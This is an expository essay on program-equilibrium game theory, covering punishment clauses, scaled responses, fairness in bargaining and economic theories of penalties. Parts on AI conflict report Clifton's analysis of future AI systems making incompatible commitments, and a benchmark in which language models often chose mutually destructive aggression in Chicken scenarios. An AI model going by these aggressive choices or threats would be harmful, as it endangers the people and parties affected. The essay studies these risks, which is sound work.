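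They compare permanent retaliation with selective punishment, in which the deviator has to cooperate while the other player defects, until a random draw ends the punishment. This rewards the wronged player, so cooperating is less risky. With the payoffs above, selective punishment withstands the doubt whenever δ is above 1/3. Permanent retaliation is therefore harsher for both players but less robust.

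For the same reason, lower payoffs off the path can make cooperation harder. Chassang and Takahashi imagine two firms in a joint venture that become more dependent on each other, so that abandoning the venture becomes less profitable but being abandoned becomes much more costly. If b falls from 1.5 to 1.3 while c rises from 0.5 to 1.1, the required δ falls from 33% to 23% when the firms have no doubts, but rises from 50% to 58% when they do.

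When programs read each other accurately, a program that defects against defectors is never exploited, so players have no incentive to defect preemptively. Punishing with Wreck restores that incentive. Suppose a player must choose between a FairBot and a program that always defects, and believes the partner has submitted one of the same two programs. If the FairBot punishes by defecting, it is the better choice whenever there is any chance that the partner has submitted it too. If it punishes with Wreck, it is better only when that chance is above (L − 2)/(2L − 2).

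| L | How likely the partner must be to submit the harsh FairBot |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any chance above 0% |
| 3 | Above 25% |
| 4 | Above 33% |
| 10 | Above 44% |
| 1,000 | Above 49.9% |

Each player is therefore willing to submit the harsh program only if they expect the other to do the same. If both expect the other to submit a defector, each does best to submit one too. A mild program would have avoided this outcome.

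### Commitments that can't both be kept

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, treats punishments like Wreck as a possible cause of catastrophic conflict between future AI systems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks why capable, rational agents would fight if they would all prefer some other outcome. He lists three main reasons. The agents may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate on one.

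His central example of failed coordination is incompatible commitments. Each agent commits to accept only certain settlements and to punish a counterpart that refuses them. Each must commit before it knows what the others have chosen, and it can be optimal for each to insist on a narrow range of settlements. If the ranges don't overlap, both punish, as in Kokotajlo's story of two AI systems with different definitions of bullying.

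For example, suppose two agents are dividing 100, and each commits to demanding either 60 or 40. If both demand 60, each loses K. An agent that demands 40 is certain to get it, so demanding 60 is better only if the chance that the other demands 40 is above (40 + K)/(60 + K). This threshold is about 88% when K is 100 and 98% when K is 1,000. A harsher punishment makes greedy demands less attractive, so clashes should become rarer. But even when K is 1,000, both agents can be 99% sure that the other will demand 40, in which case both demand 60 and each loses 1,000.

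Clifton argues that AI systems might be good at making credible commitments and at showing each other their private information, which would address the first two causes of conflict. They could still make incompatible commitments, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others will commit to. He also warns that making commitments somewhat more credible, but not perfectly so, could lead actors to make threats more often and so increase total losses.

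In a Prisoner's Dilemma from an appendix, each player can also make the other worse off than mutual defection would. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability r that the other's program punishes FairBots but merely defects against programs that always defect, and that otherwise it is an ordinary FairBot. With Wreck as the punishment, a FairBot averages 3 − rL and a program that always defects gets 1. Always defecting is better if r is above 2/L, which is 20% when L is 10 but only 0.2% when L is 1,000.

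Clifton considers this situation implausible, though rationality alone doesn't rule it out. By this calculation, a catastrophic move can discourage cooperation even if nobody intends to use it.

### How often language models choose destructive moves

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how AI models behave when one outcome is disastrous for both sides. It is a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, including military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice. A language model wrote the scenarios from a database of AI risks, fitting each to one of six simple games. Fifteen models then recommended an action for each side. In the main results, each model played against itself.

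The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The other 39% include failures to coordinate as well as destructive choices, so that figure doesn't measure how often models choose catastrophe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. In Chicken, where mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both, both sides held back 77% of the time. Some models that usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma were cautious in Chicken. DeepSeek V3.2 chose the best outcome in 8% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 87% of Chicken games, while Qwen3 8B chose it in only 36% of Chicken games.

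The catastrophic outcome seems to have deterred aggression, but the deterrent was fragile. When Cobben and colleagues told six of the models that the two sides could exchange messages, the share of Chicken games in which both acted aggressively rose from 6% to 26%. With binding contracts, it rose to 38%. Models often chose aggression when they learned that the other side would give way. Both sides crashed because each was confident the other would hold back, much as in Clifton's account of incompatible commitments. Other interventions worked better, and a trusted mediator raised the overall share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points.

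How the researchers described the game also mattered. When they added explicit numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken scenarios, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. The same problem might affect programs that models write for games given as tables of numbers, but Cobben and colleagues did not test such programs.

The benchmark doesn't test threats written in code, because the models recommended a single move in a game played once, without seeing the other side's program or being able to commit to a punishment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs that read each other, but the harshest punishment in their Prisoner's Dilemma was ordinary defection. Neither study shows how often a model would write a catastrophic punishment clause, or how often two such clauses would both be triggered.

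## Responses scaled to the deviation

CliqueBot and FairBot respond in full to any deviation they detect, whether the partner would defect in every game or in one of twenty. In a February 2026 interview with Filan, Oesterheld asked how much a player should punish a partner who defects 5% more than expected. He said that game theory leaves many such questions open, which is why papers on program equilibrium rarely formalise how much deviation a program should tolerate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the question has a numerical answer.

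### The smallest response that deters

In the game's payoffs, defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating gives the other player 3. Suppose two players have agreed to cooperate, but one submits a program that defects with probability d. That player gains d. If the other program detects this and defects with probability f in response, the deviator loses 3f and averages

3 + d − 3f.

This is less than 3 whenever f is above d/3. The response to a program that defects 5% of the time therefore needs to be just over 1.67%, or about one game in 60. The table compares possible responses to the same 5% deviation, assuming the deviator's program doesn't react to them.

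| Response to a 5% deviation | Deviator's average | Both players' total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 5.90 |
| Defect 2% of the time | 2.99 | 5.86 |
| Defect 5% of the time (copying) | 2.90 | 5.80 |
| Always defect | 0.05 | 3.90 |
| Always play Wreck, with L = 10 | −7.00 | −14.00 |

The 2% response already makes the deviation unprofitable. Everything below it in the table only adds to the losses.

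A program can scale Wreck in the same way, by playing it with a small probability. With L = 10, a probability of 0.5% is enough to deter a 5% deviation. Whether the program uses Wreck or defection, the deviator must lose about 0.05 on average to cancel the gain. But a player who responds with Wreck also loses about 0.05, while one who responds by defecting gains a little. Wreck therefore has no advantage over defection as a scaled response in this game.

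Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, arrive at the same one-third by another route. In their model, each player picks a number instead of writing a program. A player's probability of cooperating rises with their own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's number. Each player then keeps adjusting their own number in whichever direction raises their own payoff, much as a machine-learning system does in training. Starting near the point where both cooperate half the time, this selfish adjustment leads towards cooperation if γ is above

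(T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S)

and towards defection if γ is below it. With the payoffs used here, the threshold is (4 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 4 − 1 − 0) = 1/3. A small increase in a player's own cooperation costs them 1 per unit and brings back 3γ through the other player's reaction.

The theorem describes only the direction of the first steps, but in simulations of four standard games, players began cooperating near the predicted threshold. Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other. Players who started well above the threshold reached cooperation, but those who started with no response didn't reliably do so. So even if a responsive program would benefit both players, they may not discover one by gradual adjustment.

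### How a misreading dies out

Suppose each program defects 0.4 times as often as it reads that the other will defect. Since 0.4 is above one-third, deviating doesn't pay. It is also below 1, so each reaction is smaller than the defection that provoked it.

Suppose a program somewhere in a chain of simulations wrongly concludes that its fully cooperative partner defects 10% of the time. The table shows how often each program further up the chain defects if there are no more errors.

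| Steps after the misreading | Scaled response (0.4) | Copying | All-or-nothing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.64% | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.26% | 10% | 100% |

The scaled response shrinks the error at every step, while copying passes it on unchanged. A program that fully punishes any sign of defection turns the 10% into certain defection at the first step, so every program above it has a real defection to punish.

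Any response between one-third of the deviation and all of it deters defection and fades. This range narrows as defection becomes more tempting. If defecting earned a player 2 instead of 1, the response would have to be at least two-thirds of the deviation.

The same thing happens when the players really disagree. Suppose player 1's program defects 10% of the time because its author considers that fair, and player 2's author doesn't. The programs respond to each other until player 1's defects about 12% of the time and player 2's about 5%. Player 1 averages 2.98 and player 2 averages 2.69, so player 1 gains nothing from the unusual idea of fairness, and both do far better than the 1 each they would get if both punished in full.

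Oesterheld told Filan about a related idea. In a repeated game, a player can always be slightly more cooperative than the partner was, hoping to drift towards a good outcome. He guessed that punishment alone is enough to work out which equilibria are possible, but that a robust strategy would sometimes move towards cooperation.

### Scaling with a single simulation

An ε-grounded FairBot can follow this rule without estimating how often its partner defects. When its simulation shows a defection, it defects with probability k instead of always. If g is again the probability that it cooperates without simulating its partner, a partner that defects with probability d faces defection with probability (1 − g)kd, which is proportional to d. This deters defection if (1 − g)k is above one-third.

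This design is more forgiving than the earlier ones, much as people in noisy repeated games often let a first defection pass. With g = 0.05 and k = 0.4, the program responds to a deviation of d with 0.38d. If programs have a 1% chance of misreading a simulated cooperation as a defection each time they read one, this design wrongly defects in 0.6% of games against a copy of itself, compared with 16% for the earlier design that copied every defection.

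The single simulation also works against a program that defects in every simulated round or in none, because the scaled response depends only on the average rate of defection, which this trick doesn't change.

The margin for error is small, however, because an unconditional defector averages 2.86 against this design, only 0.13 less than a cooperator would get. The player who submitted the forgiving program averages 0.38 in those games, so the design is a poor choice where many partners defect regardless of the consequences.

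### Unfair offers

In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is usually clear which move is the deviation, but in bargaining each player may sincerely believe the other is asking for too much. Yudkowsky (2013) proposes a scaled response for this case in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

In Yudkowsky's example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program will cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give the first program 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky thinks the second program should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because accepting would give every future partner a reason to offer the same bargain.

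But suppose the partner sincerely believes that 11 for the second player and 13 for themselves is fair. Accepting those terms would reward people for adopting ideas of fairness that favour them. The second player could instead accept 10 while the partner gets 11, which would not reward the partner because they would have got 12 from the equal split. The second player would get 2 less than in the equal split, but both players would do better than the 8 they would get if the bargain failed. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than in the fair one.

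An author can give a program a list of fallback outcomes, each a little worse for both players than the one before, such as payoffs of 100 and 100, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The other program has its own list, starting from a different idea of fairness. Unless one of the lists is very lopsided, the programs should be able to reach a compromise.

Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, uses random refusals instead, an idea he credits to one of Yudkowsky's stories. His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If a responder who considers $5 each fair refused every lower offer, each disagreement would destroy the whole $10. When an offer leaves the proposer $x, with x above 5, Samin's responder accepts with probability just under 5/x. The proposer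 then averages just under $5, and so gains nothing by asking for more than $5.

*Ultimatum Game*, a page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, lists how often people accepted such offers in one experimental study. The table compares these figures with Samin's rule.

| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Accepted under the rule (just under) | Responder's average | Share of the $10 lost | Accepted by people |
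|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 0% | 96% |
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 17% | 79% |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 29% | 45% |
| $2 | $8 | 62% | $1.25 | 38% | 27% |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 44% | 20% |

An honest disagreement over $1 loses about a sixth of the money instead of all of it. People are only slightly stricter than the rule when the offer is $4. A proposer facing them averages $4.74 by offering $4 and $4.80 by offering $5, so the fair offer is still slightly better. People refuse low offers far more often than is needed to make them unprofitable.

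A commenter on Samin's post suggested a simpler rule of accepting each offer with probability equal to the share offered. An even split is still the proposer's best choice, but the responder refuses it half the time. Like a harsh punishment clause, this rule creates the right incentives but destroys more value than necessary.

The same method reduces the loss in the earlier dispute over $100, where one player demands about $67 and the other thinks $50 is fair. If the second player accepts the first player's terms with a probability just under 50/67, or about 75%, they lose about a quarter of the money on average.

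If the players can shrink the deal, they can waste less money than by randomising the refusal. Suppose a proposer wants $6 and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. The responder could take the $4 on offer but agree to the proposer getting only $4.90, and the remaining $1.10 would be wasted. This loses 11% of the money, compared with 17% under random refusal, and gives the responder $4 for certain instead of $3.33 on average. However, it requires a way to destroy part of the proposer's share.

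In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed removing the penalty, so that each player gets whatever the other considers their fair share. Here the proposer would get $5 and the responder $4. The proposer would get $5 however much they demanded, so they would have no incentive to be reasonable. A commenter pointed out that a proposer who even slightly preferred to hurt the responder, or who made small errors, could do real damage. Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that without a penalty, even a few partners who accept exploitative terms would be enough to tempt everyone else into demanding them.

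### Refusing when refusal is a disaster

Samin also applies his rule to Chicken, where refusing to give way can be far worse than losing $10. Two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. If neither does, they crash and each gets −100. The fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average.

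Suppose one driver has committed to driving straight and the other swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver averages 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other averages about −4, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

When a crash is worse, a smaller chance of it is enough to deter the other driver. If each driver lost 10,000 in a crash instead of 100, refusing to swerve 0.03% of the time would be enough. But a policy of never giving way leads to larger losses as the crash gets worse.

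Human drivers would have trouble convincing each other that they randomise in exactly these proportions. One commenter asked how anyone could do so openly in real life without being accused of gambling with people's lives. In a program game, the other program can read the line of code that sets the probability.

### What a program has to know

Let F be the payoff that the program's author considers fair for the proposer, x what the proposer would get under their own terms, and D what the proposer gets if the program refuses. To make overreaching unprofitable, the program has to accept with a probability below

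(F − D)/(x − D).

In the Ultimatum Game, D is zero, so the limit is 5/x. If the proposer could get $2 elsewhere after a refusal, the limit for an offer that leaves them $6 would fall from 5/6 to 3/4. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a buyer who can go next door after each partial deal. Selling such a buyer only half the goods at a low price doesn't penalise them, because they can buy the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

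The program therefore needs information on what counts as fair, how far the other player's terms depart from that, and how much that player gains from them. Errors about the gain are particularly harmful. If the program calculates that the terms are worth 6 to the proposer when they are worth 7, it accepts five times in six, and the proposer averages 5.83 instead of 5. Samin advises a player who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never to give in to threats, which brings back the all-or-nothing response when the player has the least information.

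The formula doesn't determine the value of F. Yudkowsky takes it from a "magical" definition of fairness, which he assumes but doesn't supply. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a formal version of his idea, gives each player a set of outcomes in which that player doesn't count as exploited, but it doesn't specify which outcomes belong in the set.

A commenter on *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* (2026) explained why the payoffs alone can't determine F. Suppose Alice suggests that she and Bob split some apples evenly. Bob objects that each apple is worth 2 in his payoffs and only 1 in Alice's. But the units of a player's payoffs are arbitrary, so Bob could have doubled his numbers without changing anything he would do. Doubling F, x and D leaves the formula's fraction unchanged, so the arbitrary units are a problem only when choosing F.

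### Objections to random refusal

*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* argues that refusing an unfair offer is a threat. A responder who says "offer me less than $5 and we both get nothing" is promising to harm both players unless the proposer obeys. Yet people who recommend this rule usually also say that nobody should make threats or give in to them. Several commenters replied that a refusal is a threat only if it departs from a default, such as what the wider culture treats as legitimate, but they did not agree on how to identify that default. A commenter on Samin's post distinguished threats from actions the other side would take anyway for its own benefit. A bank that repossesses a house after missed mortgage payments is protecting its own money, so a borrower who ignored the warning as a threat would lose the house.

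Another commenter on Samin's post raised a different problem, using the example of a boulder rolling towards a car. The driver should swerve, because swerving won't attract more boulders. But then players have a reason to make themselves look like boulders, by appearing unable to respond to incentives. Samin replied that if someone pushed the boulder because they expected drivers to swerve, then swerving does encourage more boulders. Another commenter added that the relevant player is whoever sent the boulder and profits from it. A program may therefore have to work out who benefits from its partner's stubbornness, which the partner's code may not reveal.

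The rule can also fail when the proposer can try again. Suppose the proposer first demands $9, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offers an even split if refused. The proposer then averages $7 and the responder $3. Samin suggests refusing every early offer, explaining the rule, and randomising only on the other side's final offer. A commenter objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. The commenter knew of no rule that would let negotiations reopen in such cases without inviting exploitation, and the discussion didn't produce one. A single-round program game avoids the problem as long as the programs don't negotiate with each other before they move.

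Another commenter doubted that the losses would stay small outside simple games. In the Ultimatum Game, most reasonable ideas of fairness are close together, but people can disagree in many more ways in complicated real bargains, and random refusals might then destroy almost as much value as never giving in. Players could reduce the losses by adjusting their idea of fairness after frequent refusals, but others could then push them into accepting worse terms. Samin answers that children learning to share should adjust, but strangers bargaining with each other probably shouldn't.

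The most general objection is that the two sides are in the same position. Regardless of what the other does, a target wants to refuse at a fixed rate so that threats aren't worthwhile, and a threatener wants to threaten at a fixed rate so that refusing isn't worthwhile. If both commit to this, the threats get carried out. The commenter who raised this thought some considerations favour the targets, such as the possibility that they cooperate with each other, and others favour the threateners. Random refusal limits the damage when one side is greedy or mistaken, but it can't guarantee that the other side will give up its demands.

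### Fitting the punishment to the deviation

Scaled responses have a precedent in the theory of repeated games, though for a different reason. The economist Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that in repeated games where everyone moves at the same time, players can sustain any equilibrium pattern of play with a single punishment for each player, used for all of that player's deviations, large or small.

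*When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that using the same punishment for every deviation fails in some repeated games where players move in turn. A player who moves later in the same round can punish a deviation at once, but may have to give up something to do it. That player then needs a later reward, which may also benefit the deviator.

The simplest example has two periods. In the first, a firm decides whether to enter another firm's market with one of two products. The incumbent wants to keep it out, and can fight the first product at some cost to itself but can't fight the second. In the second period, both firms earn the same amount, which is 6, 4 or 2 depending on which outcome they coordinate on. The table shows a plan that keeps the newcomer out.

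| First period | First-period payoffs (newcomer, incumbent) | Second-period payoff to each | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0, 11 | 6 | 6, 17 |
| Enters with product 1, incumbent fights | 1, 5 | 4 | 5, 9 |
| Enters with product 1, incumbent gives in | 6, 6 | 2 | 8, 8 |
| Enters with product 2 | 3, 3 | 2 | 5, 5 |

The newcomer gets 6 by staying out. If the incumbent fights the first product, the newcomer gets 5 by entering with either product. The incumbent does fight the first product, because fighting earns it 9 in total and giving in earns it 8.

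No single second-period payoff would work after both kinds of entry. If it were 2 after a fight as well, the incumbent would get only 7 by fighting, so it would give in. If it were 4 after product 2, the newcomer would get 7 by entering, so it would enter. *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives a similar example in which the second-period payoff has to be between 3 and 4 after one deviation and no more than 2 after the other.

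A punishment that fits the deviation isn't necessarily proportional to it. In another example from the 2015 paper, two partners each invest in a joint project in every round. Player 1 then offers player 2 a share of the revenue. If player 2 refuses, both lose their investment for that round. Suppose the investment costs each of them 1, the revenue is 4, and a payoff in the next round is worth half as much to them as one now. In the equilibrium that is best for player 2, player 1 offers 2 in every round, and player 2 responds to lower offers as follows:

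- If player 1 offers at least 1 but less than 2, player 2 accepts, and the partners never invest together again.
- If player 1 offers less than 1, player 2 refuses, both lose their investment, and in the next round they go back to investing and sharing as before.

A slightly low offer ends the partnership, while a very low one leads to a single costly standoff. Player 2 isn't willing to reject a slightly low offer for the sake of future rounds, so only the end of the partnership can deter such an offer. But the end of the partnership can't deter a very low offer, because player 1 would keep almost all the revenue before leaving. If player 2 had to respond to all low offers the same way, player 1 could be made to offer at most 1.5.

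Mailath and colleagues also study cases where two players must refuse a bribe for the punishment to work. The player who refuses the larger bribe needs the larger reward. In one of their games, a single reward scheme sustains cooperation only if players value the next round at least half as much as the current one, while a tailored scheme works if they value it at least a third as much.

The difference disappears when players care enough about the future, and it depends on players choosing at the time whether to carry out a punishment. A submitted program has no such choice and needs no reward for punishing, so Tennenholtz's construction can sustain every possible equilibrium payoff with one punishment for each deviator. The case for scaling responses in program games therefore rests on the possibility of misreadings and honest disagreements. The result of Mailath and colleagues matters mainly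 where the program's owner, or a third party, still has to agree to carry out the punishment.

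## When a mild response is not enough

An ε-grounded FairBot that punishes only some of the defections it sees in simulation only narrowly deters a constant defector. If the defector is a little harder to catch than the author assumed, or gains a little more by defecting, the threat no longer deters it. In some games, even the harshest available response is too weak to deter defection.

### Defections that the simulations do not track

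Cooper and colleagues give a two-player example, a variant of the earlier game. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2 and have it doubled. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. The players agree that player 1 will send the money and player 2 will be fair, which leaves player 1 with $4 and player 2 with $2. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program and keeps the $3 if the simulated player is greedy. Player 2 then gets nothing, which is the worst that player 1 can do to them.

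Player 2 can still profit by submitting a program that is greedy with a small private probability q. The simulation and the real program use different random numbers, so each is greedy with probability q, independently of the other. If q is 1/4, player 1 sends the money in three-quarters of the games in which the real program is greedy, and player 2 averages $2.25 instead of $2.

Player 2 usually gains by defecting, unlike a defector who faces CliqueBot, and player 1 mostly punishes in games where player 2 was going to be fair. When q is small, player 2 gains 4 in a share q of games and loses 2 in a separate share of the same size. A punishment that took at least 4 from player 2 would deter defection for every q, so a harsher move would be useful if player 1 had one.

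Player 1 can get the same result by running two simulations. Cooper and colleagues have player 1's program run them on independent random numbers and send the money only if both show a fair player. Player 2 then averages $1.69 at q = 1/4 and less than $2 at any q above zero. If each simulation has the same small chance of a false alarm, running two costs an honest player 2 as much on average as doubling the punishment, without the larger loss in any single game.

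This works because player 2's honest program doesn't simulate any other program. If two programs each had a 95% chance of simulating the other twice, the simulations would multiply, and the programs would finish in only about 5% of games. The designs that simulate a whole history avoid this problem.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem. A player loses 3 when the other defects, whatever the player's own move, so it doesn't matter whether the punishment comes in the same game as the deviation. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation works without shared random numbers whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

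With three players, the punishers' programs also simulate independently of one another, so they may not punish in the same game. In the game of the three pirates, two pirates have to hire lawyers in the same game to stop a defector. The table shows pirate 1's average payoff from defecting with probability q. Always cooperating earns 10.

| q | Others punish by defecting | Others punish by hiring lawyers |
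|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.27 | 10.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.66 | 10.75 |
| 0.9 | 12.61 | 9.87 |
| 1 | 14.00 | 9.00 |

Defecting deters a pirate whose probability of defecting, q, is low, and lawyers deter one whose q is close to 1. The other programs can't choose their response based on q, because their simulations show defection in every round or in none. At q = 0.75, neither response deters the pirate.

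Programs that simulate in other ways have the same difficulty. Cooper and colleagues show that such a program has a depth in each game, set by its random numbers, and can see only deviations at smaller depths. Pirate 1 can pick a depth that their own program reaches at least three-quarters of the time and defect only from there on. To deter this, pirate 2's program has to go deeper at least three-quarters of the time. Pirate 2 could then do the same at that greater depth, so pirate 1's program would have to go deeper still, again at least three-quarters of the time, and so on without end.

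This is why the full folk theorem fails for programs that only simulate each other and share no random numbers. Tennenholtz's programs, however, compare text and could sustain full cooperation among the pirates.

Here, a punishment most needs to work when one pirate uses it alone. If any pirate could sink part of the treasure and reduce everyone's payoff by slightly more than 2, the threat would deter pirate 1 at every q, even though two pirates doing this would take only a little over 4 from a defector, while two lawyers take 5.

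### Gains larger than the author assumed

A response just strong enough to deter defection also fails if the author underestimates the temptation. Suppose the partner gains 1 + b from each defection, instead of the usual 1. A program that defects 0.4 times as often as its partner reduces the partner's payoff by 1.2 for each of the partner's defections, so it deters only if b is below 0.2. If b is 1, the partner always defects and averages 3.8, while the author averages 0.4. A program that copied every defection would have deterred this partner and earned its author 3.

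Misreadings die out along a chain of simulations only if each program responds with less than the full deviation, but such a response can't deter a partner whose b is 2 or more. Constant defection can't deter that partner either. If b is below L, Wreck deters a partner who is certain to be caught.

The partner who keeps defecting in this example treats the punishment as a price, which is how the economist Gary Becker described punishment in an essay first published in 1968. In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the time on something else, and a convicted offender has paid for the offence. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, concluded that if catching and fining people cost nothing, the right fine would equal the harm done. People would still commit offences that were worth more to them than the harm, and the fines would compensate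 everyone else.

Some deviations in program games are worth allowing on these terms. A partner whose b is 4 gains 5 by defecting, while the author loses 3. If the partner could transfer 3 to the author, nobody would be worse off than under mutual cooperation. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma the author can only withhold cooperation. The partner then loses 3 and the author gains 1, so two-thirds of the partner's loss benefits nobody.

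Becker compares punishments by how much society loses for each unit the offender loses. This ratio is about zero for fines and above 1 for prison. Defection's ratio is 2/3, and Wreck's is 2 because it makes the punisher lose as much as the deviator. Wreck is therefore a very poor penalty for deviations that the author would sometimes accept, and makes sense only for those the author wants to prevent altogether.

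### High fines and rare checks

Becker also gave the classic argument for severe penalties. If offenders care only about the average punishment, a fine of 1,000 that catches one offender in a hundred deters as well as a fine of 10 that catches everyone, and it saves most of the cost of policing. He concluded that in this case the state should make the chance of conviction almost zero and raise the penalty to match. Carr-Hill and Stern, in *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control*, showed that his model has no finite best penalty when punishing is free. Similarly, the argument for harsh threats between programs sets no upper limit on L.

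The same argument applies when an author wants to save computing time by having the program read only some partners' code. Suppose the program checks a partner with probability p and otherwise cooperates. A check always catches a defector, but it also wrongly flags 1% of honest partners. The program punishes flagged partners with Wreck, using the smallest L that deters defection.

| Share of games checked | Smallest L | Chance that an honest partner meets Wreck | Average loss to that partner |
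|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.01 | 1 in 200 | 0.005 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,009 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 |

A program that punishes with plain defection would have to check its partner's code in at least a third of games. With Wreck, it can check far less often, and the average loss to an honest partner hardly grows, because fewer checks also mean fewer false alarms. A program that checks every game but reads code badly doesn't have this advantage, since its false alarms don't become rarer as it misses more defectors.

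The author does worse when a partner defects regardless. If checks happen in one game in 100 and L is 100, the author averages −0.97 against such a partner, compared with 1 for a program that always checks and defects.

Becker explained why real penalties are finite. Judges generally believe that certainty deters better than severity, which he took as a sign that offenders like risk. This point has no equivalent in program games, because the payoffs already reflect the players' attitudes to risk. Becker also suggested that people may dislike punishing a few offenders severely while others escape, and that juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is very high. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) adds that a fine equal to a person's entire wealth can be best when everyone is equally rich, but that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally lower than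 the wealth of the richest person.

### Penalties that almost never fire

The economist James Mirrlees found an even stronger case for extreme penalties. He studied an employer who can't see how hard an employee works, only a result that also depends on luck. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999, written in 1975) gives conditions under which the employer can come as close as they like to the outcome they would get by observing the work directly.

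Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the method. The employer pays a fixed wage unless the result falls below a cutoff, and imposes a fixed punishment if it does. The employer then makes the cutoff more and more lenient and the punishment more and more severe. If luck follows a normal distribution, an extremely bad result is far more likely after low effort than after high effort, so the employer almost never punishes a hard worker.

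The same scheme can be tried on programs. Suppose a reader gives each partner a score that averages 0 for cooperators and −1 for defectors, with a standard deviation of 1, and plays Wreck if the score is below a cutoff. L is again the smallest value that deters defection.

| Cutoff | Defectors caught | Smallest L | Average loss to a cooperator | The same, if 1 in 10,000 partners looks terrible by accident |
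|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| −2 | 16% | 6.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| −3 | 2.3% | 46 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.13% | 760 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| −5 | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.01 | 3.20 |

In the fourth column, a harsher threat is always better. The last column adds a very small chance that something unrelated to the partner's intentions, such as a corrupted file, produces an extremely low score. The best L is then about 46, and with a threat of 32,000, a cooperator loses more than the entire payoff from cooperating. The scheme works only if the author knows the probability of events that may never have occurred in testing.

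Holmström calls Mirrlees's example "extremely unrealistic" because it also assumes that the employee can shift only the average result. A salesperson who can track their progress towards a monthly target may delay sales until the next month once they have met the target or can no longer meet it. Paying the same commission on every sale removes the incentive to do this. A program that can estimate its own score could similarly defect as much as possible without reaching the cutoff, whereas under a scaled response each extra defection increases the punishment.

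Other work supports the stark scheme when there is a lot of data. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) found that as an employer learns more about an employee's behaviour, contracts with only two wage levels and a lenient cutoff approach the ideal outcome at the fastest possible rate, while contracts that pay in proportion to results approach it much more slowly. An author who can run a partner's program thousands of times may therefore do better with a lenient cutoff and one clear penalty, provided the program can't behave differently in the tests.

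### Uniform penalties and reluctant juries

Using the maximum penalty for everything also gives offenders no reason to choose a smaller offence over a larger one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, pointed out that a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Penalties that rise with the offence discourage the larger one, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

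This applies fully to programs. Suppose a program catches any departure from full cooperation nine times in ten and always responds with Wreck at L = 10. A partner who has some outside reason to defect in 5% of games averages −5.995, and would do slightly better, at −5.9, by defecting in all of them. When the program misses the deviation, its author gets 2.85 from a partner who defects in 5% of games and 0 from one who always defects. The harsh clause still deters partners who have no reason to deviate, but it gives anyone who will deviate anyway a reason to do as much damage as possible. An author can avoid this by scaling the response to the size of the deviation, as long as the program can tell small deviations from large ones.

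The other reply to Becker is that people may be less willing to apply a harsher penalty. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argued that courts which require proof beyond reasonable doubt convict less often as the penalty rises, so maximal penalties for every offence may encourage crime. If courts convict half of all offenders when the fine is 10 but only 4% when it is 100, the average punishment falls from 5 to 4. Becker notes that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries set the death penalty for lesser offences, but that the authorities seldom carried it out.

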